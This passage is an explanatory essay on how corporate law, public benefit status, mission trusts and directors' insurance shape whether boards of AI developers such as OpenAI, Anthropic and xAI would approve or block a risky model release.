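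### Texas and Nevada

SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and DLA Piper reports that other companies have since left Delaware. Texas wrote a strong business judgment rule into statute in 2025. Nevada, where Elon Musk originally incorporated xAI, has had a similar rule for longer.

| | Delaware | Texas (listed companies) | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can directors owe damages for gross negligence? | Yes, unless the charter excludes it, as most do | No | No, unless the charter allows it |
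| Can they owe damages for knowingly breaking the law? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | One share | Up to 3% of the shares, if the company sets a minimum | One share |

In Texas and Nevada, plaintiffs generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Directors who failed to set up any safety reporting might escape liability there, though they could lose in Delaware. The Texas ownership threshold for suing on the company's behalf could matter even more. At SpaceX's listing value of $1.77 trillion, a 3% minimum would require shareholders to hold $53 billion of shares between them before they could sue.

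Nevada also expressly allows directors to consider the interests of customers, creditors, the community and society. A Nevada board has a stronger legal basis than a Delaware board for refusing a dangerous release, and less risk of liability if it approves one. All three states make directors liable for knowingly breaking the law, so a statute that banned unreasonably dangerous releases would bind SpaceX's directors in Texas as well.

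## Public benefit corporations

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Directors of a PBC are not bound by the rule that help for outsiders must mainly benefit the shareholders (*Why Public Benefit Corporations?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). If PBC status makes directors protect outsiders, the assumption that directors act for the owners is wrong at two of the leading developers.

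### What Delaware requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is only eight sections long, and ordinary corporate law applies except where those sections differ.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any improvement, or reduction in harm, for people other than the shareholders, so preventing AI disasters would qualify. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic (2026) now describes its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but neither version specifies how much risk a board may accept.

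Directors must balance shareholders' returns, the stated benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, including anyone a model might injure. But the statute doesn't weight or rank these three considerations.

Directors who make such a decision meet the legal standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, so a founder with $20 billion of stock can vote on a release. Without a conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause, which shields directors from damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. At a company with such a clause, directors without a conflict would therefore owe no damages for getting the balance wrong.

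The company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The statement covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board picks the objectives and standards, an AI developer could report on medical research and free access for schools without ever estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter requires it to.

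### Who can enforce the balance

People harmed by an AI release cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance their interests against those of shareholders, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of their interests. Only shareholders can sue over that balance. A single share is enough to sue at an ordinary company, but here the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

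At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. If the company had stayed private, 2% of it would have cost about $30 billion. OpenAI is still private, and at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the minimum 2% stake is worth $25 billion. Its nonprofit and Microsoft each own about a quarter of the company (Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*), but most other investors and employees would have to combine their shares to reach 2%.

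A campaign group could afford $2 million of Anthropic shares, but to bring a derivative suit it would have to buy them before the decision it wanted to challenge. The court would then judge the directors by the same lenient standard as in any other shareholder's suit.

Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could in principle also sue. However, the minimum shareholding applies to "any action" to enforce the balancing requirement, with no exception for the state, so the attorney general would probably need other legal grounds. The state may have such grounds against OpenAI, which committed in negotiations with the attorney general to put safety first (Delaware News, 2025).

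### One release and two boards

Suppose the company in the opening example is a PBC, and its board must decide whether to approve the release with a 1% chance of catastrophe. On average, the release gains the owners $84 billion and costs society $61 billion.

A cautious board might read the test results, question the safety team and decide against the release. Its minutes might record that the release would probably have made shareholders richer, but that the danger to other people outweighed this gain. A shareholder's suit would almost certainly fail, because the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could share.

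The board of an ordinary corporation could also refuse a release that might cause more harm than the company is worth. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form matters more when the harm would cost the company little, for example because nobody could trace it to the model or sue over it. An ordinary board would have to find a benefit to shareholders in holding back, whereas a PBC's board could cite the harm to victims. A PBC's board could probably also accept a careful buyer's offer over a higher one from a reckless buyer, though *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) reports that lawyers worry about the lack of precedent on PBC takeovers.

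A board eager to release the model reads the same papers and approves. It records in its minutes that the model will help doctors and scientists, that the revenue will pay for safety research, and that a rival will soon release something similar. The directors may also dispute the calculation. Society breaks even if users gain $62 billion beyond what they pay, or if the true risk is 0.6%, and nobody can measure either figure well enough to prove the board wrong.

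Even directors who accepted the $61 billion loss might be legally safe. The statute requires them to consider the potential victims and balance the interests, but they may still decide against the victims and need not choose whatever is best in total. A court could intervene only if no sensible person would have approved the decision. A plaintiff would have a better chance by showing that the board never read the test results, or that a director had a side deal with a customer. Both decisions are probably lawful, but neither outcome is certain because, as Latsonas points out, Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

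A shareholder who wanted to stop a board eager to release an AI would also have to learn of the decision in time. Companies make these decisions in private, and the statement to shareholders may arrive two years later.

### How xAI left

Directors may be able to escape this duty by turning the PBC into an ordinary company. In 2020 Delaware cut the vote needed to turn an ordinary company into a PBC from two-thirds of the shares to a majority. A majority is also enough for the reverse change, according to *AI Governance*, by the venture capital firm Variant. At Anthropic, the founders' company could supply that majority alone, unless the charter requires a larger vote. But the board would have to propose the change first, and a trust elects most of the directors (see *Trusts, foundations and founder shares that control the board*).

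xAI shows how little notice anyone may take. Elon Musk's company registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as an ordinary business, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's online registry. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) recounts what followed. In April 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, and in May 2024 it gave up the status without announcing it. It nevertheless described itself in court as a benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025.

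Nevada's law is stricter than Delaware's in several ways, as Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2026) shows.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Outside standard for the report | Optional | Required, but without an audit |
| Who may sue | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of a listed company's shares if that is less | The company, any director, a shareholder with 2% of a class, an owner of 5% of the parent company, or anyone the charter names |
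| Vote needed to leave | Majority | Two-thirds of every class of shares |

If xAI followed Nevada law when it gave up its benefit corporation status, holders of at least two-thirds of every class of shares approved the change, including any class that normally had no vote. This requirement protects the public only if some large shareholders want to keep the status. xAI had also promised very little as a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", repeats Nevada's legal definition of a public benefit and doesn't mention AI.

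When investors valued xAI at $50 billion, the law firm Farrell Fritz asked in *From Algorithms to Altruism* whether they had overlooked the risk that a benefit corporation would put society ahead of their returns. The firm had missed that xAI was by then no longer a benefit corporation.

### How PBCs behave

Dorff and colleagues studied every Delaware PBC they could find that raised money from early-stage investors between 2013 and 2019, except Laureate Education, a listed company they judged too unusual to include. The 295 companies raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Nine of the ten investors involved in the largest sums were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

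PBCs raised less per round than other companies backed by the same investors, with a median of $2 million against $2.9 million. The gap was small for young companies but wide in later rounds, where the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others. PBCs still raised less after adjustment for company age, stage, industry and year.

Investors may have put in less because they expected PBC status to reduce profits, or because they found these particular businesses less promising. The study can't separate the two explanations. But for-profit funds are unlikely to have invested so widely if they had expected directors to sacrifice most of the profit. PBCs that sold to consumers raised about twice as much per company as the others, which is consistent with some using the status as advertising. Dorff and colleagues mention that possibility but say their data can't confirm it.

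The study measured who invested and how much, but didn't examine the terms investors demanded, so it can't show whether they used contracts to weaken the public benefit. It also isn't a good guide to companies the size of Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single round earlier in 2026, about 25 times as much as all the companies in the sample combined.

The evidence on reporting is less favorable to benefit corporations. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray collected a sample of them from four states and found that only 8% had produced a benefit report. Dorff and colleagues, who cite the study, say that none of the four states' laws set an express penalty for not reporting. Large listed companies would probably do better because they have lawyers to meet reporting deadlines, but Delaware's statute sets no penalty either.

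*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study of listed companies, argues that the statute's default rules undermine the "commitment value" of public benefit status, meaning that investors, customers and employees can't rely on it as a promise. A company could change some of those defaults in its charter by requiring itself to publish its benefit statement every year, submit to outside certification, and treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty, which would expose its directors to damages.

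Greg Curtis runs the nonprofit that owns shares in Patagonia, a clothing company that many people consider one of the most successful PBCs, but he has a similar worry. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" because it gives managers so much freedom in running the business and reporting on themselves.

None of these studies covers catastrophic risk. They don't compare accidents at PBCs and ordinary companies, or record how often a PBC's board gave up revenue to protect outsiders.

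### When an organisation with a mission adopts the form

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, that the public benefit corporation statute does not work as intended at OpenAI because lawmakers wrote it for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose. OpenAI started with a public purpose and adopted the form in October 2025 to make profit legitimate.

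The statute protects directors of an ordinary company that becomes a PBC when they give up profit for the mission, but Goldblatt argues that at OpenAI it protects directors who give up some of the mission for profit. Exculpation then frees them from damages for the decisions that most need policing. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, a court has no benchmark for judging whether they struck the right balance. Not For Private Gain made a related objection before the restructuring, warning that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to advance OpenAI's charitable mission.

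OpenAI's rules partly answer this criticism. The company's directors must ignore investors on safety and security matters, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A release with a 1% chance of catastrophe is plainly a safety matter. Goldblatt's argument applies better to budgets, deadlines and staffing, where commercial pressure can build without anyone calling for a safety decision. Goldblatt doubts that even a stricter PBC law would address that pressure or stop an executive who bypassed the board.

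Goldblatt tests the argument on a confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate protections for its mission, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. A single episode is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic's PBC status may have made it easier to risk revenue. But both companies were PBCs, so that status can't explain why they acted differently.

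The best defence of public benefit corporations (PBCs) assumes that directors want to do the right thing. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards which take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, beyond its effect on profit. In the example, a PBC's board could openly apply society's limit of about 0.6% instead of the owners' 6%, and any new directors elected through an impatient investor's efforts would have the same duty.

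Whether a public benefit corporation (PBC) acts differently from other companies depends largely on who appoints its board. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that PBCs are unlikely to do so, because their shareholders have the same powers as shareholders in other companies, including the power to replace the board.

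## Trusts, foundations and founder shares that control the board

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given power over the board to *mission guardians*, meaning people who answer to the company's mission and only partly, or not at all, to its investors. With guardians in place, one can't assume that the people who decide on a release act for the owners. Anthropic has said that its public benefit status gives directors "legal latitude" to weigh the harm a new system might do, but that it wanted guardians because it didn't think this was enough for the problems it expected transformative AI to bring.

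Whether guardians would refuse a release depends partly on how much of the company they own. In the opening example, a release with a 1% chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe gains the owners $84 billion on average and costs other people $145 billion in expected uncovered harm. A sole owner would refuse only if they valued a dollar of other people's losses at more than 58 cents of their own money. A foundation with 26% of the shares would expect to gain $22 billion and would refuse if it valued that dollar at more than 15 cents, while a trustee with no shares would refuse if they cared about the losses at all.

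That trustee might also refuse releases that do more good than harm, because a trustee who thought only about the danger would lose nothing by refusing. Owning no shares removes the financial reason to favour risk, but it doesn't give trustees a financial reason to judge risk correctly.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI dropped its profit caps and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. State attorneys general supervise American charities, so OpenAI negotiated the change with those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

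*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the foundation can also veto major transactions, and the directors of the business must ignore investors on safety and security.

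Under that last rule, the owners' $84 billion doesn't count in the decision, though a director may still approve the release for other reasons.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these terms protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that many of the same people sit on both boards, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried and Reiter found that all but one of the foundation's directors were also directors of the business, so they mostly supervise themselves.

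OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the foundation owns 26% of the business, so even a director who serves only the foundation knows that a successful release will bring it more money to give away.

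### Anthropic's trust and its founders

At Anthropic, the trustees who choose directors have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts whose power to choose directors would grow over time. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That right comes from a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder matters.

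A company owned by seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on everything else, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven can decide how to vote it. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

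The seven founders together also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly 9% of Anthropic. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would own less than 2% and still cast most of the votes. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but they also have a financial stake, and a founder with a fortune in the company becomes much less cautious when a rival might overtake it.

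Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little reason to avoid them. At Meta and Alphabet, though, the founders' votes come with no trust or public benefit charter, and the founders can ignore cautious investors as well as impatient ones.

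The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on an additional approval for one of its four seats, according to Zinner. Without that approval, the trust can fill only three seats, the same number as the founders. Earlier in 2026 the trust did not have a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, records that Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. The vacancy left three trust-elected directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break ties.

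Before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" at Anthropic that let a supermajority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The founders now have a majority of the general vote, so outside shareholders can't win such a vote without them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold Class E shares, which give them no claim on profits and let them vote on only a few matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

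| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Directors of the foundation | Trustees, and in part the seven founders |
| Their financial stake | The foundation owns 26% and has a right to more | Trustees none, founders about 9% |
| Directors they choose | All | Trustees four, founders three |
| Power over a single release | The safety committee can halt it | Trustees have none, except through the directors they choose |
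| Who can overrule them | No investor | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

### A disputed release at each company

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff estimate the 1% risk and advise against the release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. In this example, Altman approves the release because he expects a rival to release something similar within weeks. The Safety and Security Committee can still stop it, and no investor can reverse the committee's decision. Whether the committee stops the release depends on whether it hears about the staff's objection in time and whether its members are willing to overrule Altman, whom most of their fellow directors also supervise at the business.

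Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to refer a release to Anthropic's board when executives want to go ahead and safety staff object. The trustees can't forbid the release themselves, because the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

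The dispute could still reach the board through its safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. If all four of the trust's seats are filled and those directors vote against the release, the board blocks it. If one of them sides with the three directors the founders elect, the release goes ahead. The trustees can remove that director, but the model may be on sale before they find a replacement. Even if all four vote against the release, the founders and employees can combine to overrule the trust.

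If the founders who run Anthropic want to hold a model back and investors want it released, outside shareholders can't force a release, because they can't replace a single director. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders, in their letter to investors, keep open the option of moving more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. Their example is a model that Anthropic at first withheld from wide release because its hacking abilities were too strong. Anthropic's structure is therefore much better at protecting founders who choose caution than at making founders cautious.

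### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Only one board charged with protecting a leading AI developer's mission has openly confronted the company's head. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal.

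People still disagree about whether safety was the cause. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about AI safety. OpenAI's new directors commissioned that review, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing it. If the review is right, the episode didn't test whether guardians can stop a dangerous product.

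The two explanations overlap, however, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it can't judge the danger of a release. The directors also gave staff very little reason to accept the company's likely collapse. An employee with valuable shares might have accepted a loss to prevent a disaster, but the directors didn't mention one when they accused Altman of lacking candour.

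The dismissal may also have made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter point out that researchers known for their concern about safety, including Ilya Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. Some of them might have left anyway, and nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had not acted. But the directors lost influence by using their strongest power.

### Ben & Jerry's

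Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company where guardians could override investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's "social mission". These directors would choose their own successors. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counter-boycotts, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court against each other. Fortune (2026) reports that seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever lost billions in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, although some of the loss had other causes, such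 as Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022.

The directors also failed to stop sales that they considered contrary to the company's mission. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Three years later Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses, so the directors can't impose costs on it again. Fried told Fortune that he had assumed nobody would copy such "an ill-considered arrangement".

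### Doing too little and doing too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that they will do too little, because they have no financial reason to pursue the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to put profit first. But guardians also don't answer to investors or share their interests, so they can ruin the investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".

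A small calculation shows when blocking a release defeats its purpose. Suppose a company's release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the guardians block it, the staff may leave for a less careful rival, whose version would carry a 2% chance. Let q be the probability that they leave. Blocking the release leaves a risk of

q × 2%

which is below 1% only if q is less than one half. At OpenAI about 91% of the staff threatened to go. If q had been that high, blocking the release would have raised the risk to 1.8%. If the rival were as careful as the company, blocking the release could never raise the risk, whatever the staff did. The objection is therefore strongest where a reckless competitor is hiring.

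Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since one was a political dispute about ice cream and the other may not have been about safety. Investors' losses also don't show that guardians went too far. Refusing the release in the opening example costs the owners $84 billion on average and is still right for society, so guardians who never cost investors money would be useless. The better evidence for Fried and Reiter's claim is that both boards ended up further from their own goals.

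OpenAI's guardians also have a milder power than they had in 2023, because the safety committee can now halt one model without dismissing anybody. Employees who would quit to follow a popular chief executive may not quit over a postponed launch. Fried and Reiter, however, think the restructuring did little to reduce the danger, because investors still can't remove the guardians.

Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's kill switch to deter trustees from overreaching, and they recommend it to other companies. But shareholders could also use it to punish trustees who are right. Shareholders who cared only about their returns from the company would want to remove any trustee who blocked a release with an $84 billion gain, even though the trust exists to block such releases. A supermajority rule would protect the trustees only if enough shareholders had diversified investments that the release could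 hurt, or cared about the people at risk.

After the listing, it is the founders and employees who can overrule the trust, so that threat no longer comes mainly from outside investors. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. Zinner adds that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and rent, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. The founders and employees may use their power more wisely than investors would, because they work on the models, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money on the next release.

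Guardians may also be more active than they appear. The parties at Ben & Jerry's kept their conflict out of public view for two decades, and a trustee can likewise ask for a delay without announcing it. Trustees also have reputations to protect. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve who joined the trust in June 2026, presumably doesn't want to be remembered for overlooking a disaster. But outsiders can't count the releases that guardians have quietly changed, so claims about their private influence are hard to check.

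### Lawsuits and promises

Elon Musk lost Musk v. OpenAI in May 2026 because he filed his claims too late. Anyone else who suspects that guardians have failed would also find it hard to file in time, since outsiders often learn of boardroom decisions long after they are made. The attorneys general obtained more than Musk did, without a trial, because OpenAI did not want them to object to its restructuring.

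Guardians can also use a company's public promises to argue against a release. If a developer has committed to pause when a model reaches a certain level of danger, a director only needs to show that the model has reached it. Without that commitment, the director has to persuade executives who know far more about the model that this release is too dangerous. Dropping a commitment also has a legal effect in California, where developers must follow the safety plans they publish.

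In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics attacked the change in a public statement that November. Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's later prospectus a preference for industry-wide slowdowns, which would explain the change. That preference is harder to justify when a developer's own model might act in ways nobody intended, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make that model any safer to release.

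In the same month, the trust gained the right to choose most of the directors. The trustees have no authority over strategy, so they could have resisted the change only through directors they had already chosen or by replacing them. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 shows that the company will still slow down on its own for a time. But the founders' letter describes slowing down only as an option, so the trustees can't enforce it.

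### What guardians need in order to act

A trust or foundation can't stop a release it doesn't know about. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to give its trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Selling access to a model isn't a transfer, because the company keeps the model. The reports of danger that California requires go to officers and directors, not to trustees. OpenAI's foundation is better placed to learn of a release because most of its directors also sit on the board of the business, but this overlap makes them less independent.

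They also need people who can judge whether a safety test is informative. Anthropic describes its trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When it filed its prospectus, four of the five seats were filled, by Bernanke; Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees don't need to test models themselves, but they would have to rely on someone who does, and Shah and Fontaine have other organisations to run. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access, and they could help if they reported to the trustees as well as to management.

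The trust's independence depends on who chooses its trustees. The founders helped to select Anthropic's first trustees, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees now elect new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, so a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others could lose the seat within a year. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before making appointments, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, which allows an executive to serve on it.

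A company can also launch a model in a day, and trustees may take much longer to act. The trust left a seat on Anthropic's board empty for about five months in 2026. A committee with standing authority to halt a release, like OpenAI's, can act much faster than trustees who must first replace a director.

The trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. Once their special share lapses, ordinary shareholders will decide general votes, while the trust will keep its right to elect most of the board. According to KSL, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for outsiders to take over a board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until the share lapses, the trust has the least power over the people who make release decisions.

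Guardians need a credible threat. Dismissing the chief executive is a poor one if most of the staff will leave too, and a smaller demand can achieve more. Suppose the guardians insist on a delay for repairs that cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, and there is a 5% chance that the staff leave for the rival with the 2% risk. The overall risk is then about 0.3%, compared with 1.8% in the version where 91% of the staff were ready to leave. Guardians can improve those odds by explaining the danger to employees before the confrontation, which OpenAI's directors did not do in 2023. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust alone, so the trustees would need the support of only one of those groups to avoid being overruled.

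## Insurance for directors and for the company

Directors usually own shares in their company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees they gain when a risky release succeeds. The risk of paying damages from their own savings might make them more cautious, but *directors' and officers' insurance* removes most of that risk. It covers claims against a company's leaders personally and some claims against the company. *Liability insurance* pays outsiders whom the company has injured. It could make a developer more careful if the insurer inspects the safeguards and charges more when they are weak. The argument's fourth premise is that nothing else makes decision-makers take into account the harm a company can't pay for, and insurers are an obvious possible counterexample.

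### Indemnification and the three parts of a directors' policy

Companies normally promise their directors and officers *indemnification*, which means paying their legal costs and some of their liabilities. Delaware allows this if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they weren't harming the company. But damages in a derivative suit go to the company, so a company that covered them would be paying itself. In those suits, Delaware lets the company pay its directors' legal costs but not a settlement or judgment, though the company can buy insurance to cover those.

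A directors' policy has three parts, known as sides.

| Part | When the insurer pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | The company is bankrupt, or the law forbids it to indemnify | The director or officer |
| Side B | The company has indemnified a director or officer | The company |
| Side C | Investors sue the company itself, usually for misleading them | The company |

Suppose a release causes a disaster and the developer survives. Investors sue the company and its chief executive, alleging that the company hid the danger, which leads to claims under Sides B and C. Other shareholders bring a derivative suit over the board's decision, and Side A pays for any settlement. The three sides usually share one limit, and the company's own claims can use up money that the directors need, so many companies buy extra Side A cover.

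Directors' policies exclude fraud and illegal personal profit, but usually only after a court has made a final finding. Most suits settle before then, so the insurer usually pays. The policies also exclude bodily injury and property damage, which belong under the company's general liability insurance. If the families of people killed in an epidemic sued a developer's directors, the directors' policy would probably not pay.

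Insurance may still cover suits by shareholders over money they lost because of those deaths, and insurers did pay after the Boeing crashes. But an exclusion for any claim "arising out of" bodily injury is broader than one for claims "for" bodily injury, and might exclude the shareholders' suits too.

Even very large companies seldom buy more than a few hundred million dollars of directors' liability insurance. A $300 million limit is 0.006% of the damage from the $5 trillion cyberattack in Ball's example. The insurance is meant to protect a few people's houses and savings, and it doesn't compensate the public.

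### What directors pay themselves

Outside directors, who sit on the board but don't work for the company, almost never pay anything themselves when investors sue. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American listed companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets, despite thousands of investor lawsuits. In the best-known cases, which followed accounting scandals, Enron's outside directors paid $13 million and WorldCom's paid about $25 million.

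Plaintiffs have good reasons to settle for insurance money rather than pursue directors' savings. An insurer can pay quickly, whereas a trial might end in a finding of fraud that voids the cover. Directors' own money was at risk mainly when the company was insolvent, the insurance was too small for the loss and the evidence against them was strong. At WorldCom, the pension fund leading the case also insisted that directors pay some of their own money as a warning to others.

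A catastrophe that made an AI developer insolvent would also leave it badly underinsured, so its directors would be more exposed to personal liability than past cases suggest. Plaintiffs would still have to overcome the business judgment rule and exculpation.

### Whether cover makes boards bolder

A director might have a fortune of $20 million, including $1 million in shares of the company from the opening example. The release has a 99% chance of raising the shares' value by 6.7%, which adds about $66,000 to the director's expected wealth, and a 1% chance of wiping them out, which subtracts $10,000. The director's expected gain is therefore about $56,000.

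Without insurance, the director might also lose the other $19 million in a lawsuit after the catastrophe. If that loss were certain, it would add $190,000 to the expected loss, and the director would vote against the release. If the lawsuit had only a 10% chance of succeeding, it would add $19,000, and the director would vote in favour. So insurance changes this director's vote only if the lawsuit would have more than about a 29% chance of succeeding without it. Delaware law makes such a high chance unlikely if the board studied the danger before it voted. The lawsuit, and so the insurance, would matter more to a director who greatly fears ruin.

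Insurers could restrain boards by charging reckless ones more or refusing to cover them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and found that insurers do charge riskier companies more. But the insurers hardly monitored companies after selling them a policy, gave them little useful advice on preventing lawsuits and left them to run their own defence. At this scale, the price alone would do little to deter a board, because a premium of $30 million would be 0.03% of the $100 billion that the release might add to the company's value.

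Some studies do link more cover to worse decisions. *Managerial Opportunism?* (2002), by John Chalmers, Larry Dann and Jarrad Harford, examines 72 American companies that listed their shares between 1992 and 1996. Companies that bought more directors' cover when they listed had worse share returns over the next three years. Chalmers, Dann and Harford's explanation is that managers who knew their shares were overpriced expected lawsuits and insured themselves, though the result could also mean that cover made managers careless.

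Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou studied takeovers by Canadian companies in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes* (2011). Buyers whose leaders had more liability cover paid further above the market price for their targets, and their own share prices did worse when they announced the deals. This is closer to evidence that cover makes executives bolder, though executives who plan doubtful takeovers may also arrange more cover beforehand. The findings may not carry over to an AI catastrophe, because both studies concern shareholders' money and no board has yet faced a lawsuit over such an event, whereas overpriced takeovers are common.

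A company can also protect its directors without an insurer. In 2020 Tesla decided that directors' insurance was too expensive, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed to provide the cover personally. Directors then depend for their protection on the person they are supposed to supervise, which is a bigger problem if the board might have to refuse a release.

### What insurers would cover in late 2026

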